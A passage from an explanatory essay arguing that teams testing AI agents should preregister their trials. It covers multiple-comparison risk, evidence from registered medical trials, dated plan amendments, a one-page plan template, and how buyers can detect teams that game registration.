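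The plan also shows which result the team was looking for. Butler/Till's Gina Whelehan told Digiday that the main aim was to find out whether the process worked, and that lower fees were "not necessarily a target". The article gives at least seven measures, from fees to completed views. If seven independent measures each had a 5% chance of looking impressive by luck, at least one would do so about 30% of the time. An 82% cut in fees is too large to be luck of this kind, but it is better treated as a finding to check in another test, which could name the fee saving as its target and state the baseline.

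Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that 17 of 30 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute showed a significant benefit before 2000. After 2000, when researchers were registering such trials and naming their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years too, including the ordinary care that new treatments had to beat, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

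A registered plan allows changes as long as the team dates them. This answers teams that build agents and object that they can't commit to a plan because they learn less if they don't react to a new model or a broken tool. The lamp shop's engineer could repair the order lookup on 16 March, and the owner would add one line to the plan with the date and the reason. A team can tune its agent without registering those experiments, and needs a plan only before the measurement it intends to publish.

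One page is enough. It contains:

1. the claim, in a sentence that could turn out false;
2. the result that would count against it, which STREAM also asks developers to state;
3. the main measure, and who will grade it;
4. the number of tasks or days, and what would end the trial early;
5. who will operate the agent, and what help they may give;
6. the date on which the team will report the result, whatever it is.

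The lamp shop's owner could write this in an hour, while the assistant spent 28 hours checking replies. A company that doesn't want competitors to read its plans can keep its registration private for a limited time on a registry such as the Open Science Framework. It can also send the dated page to a customer or an auditor.

A team determined to cheat can get around registration by running the trial in secret and registering it once it knows the answer, or by registering a plan so vague that any result fits. A buyer can make this harder by asking the supplier for a list of every trial it started in the past year, with dates and results. If the supplier refuses, the buyer can't tell whether a single published success was typical.
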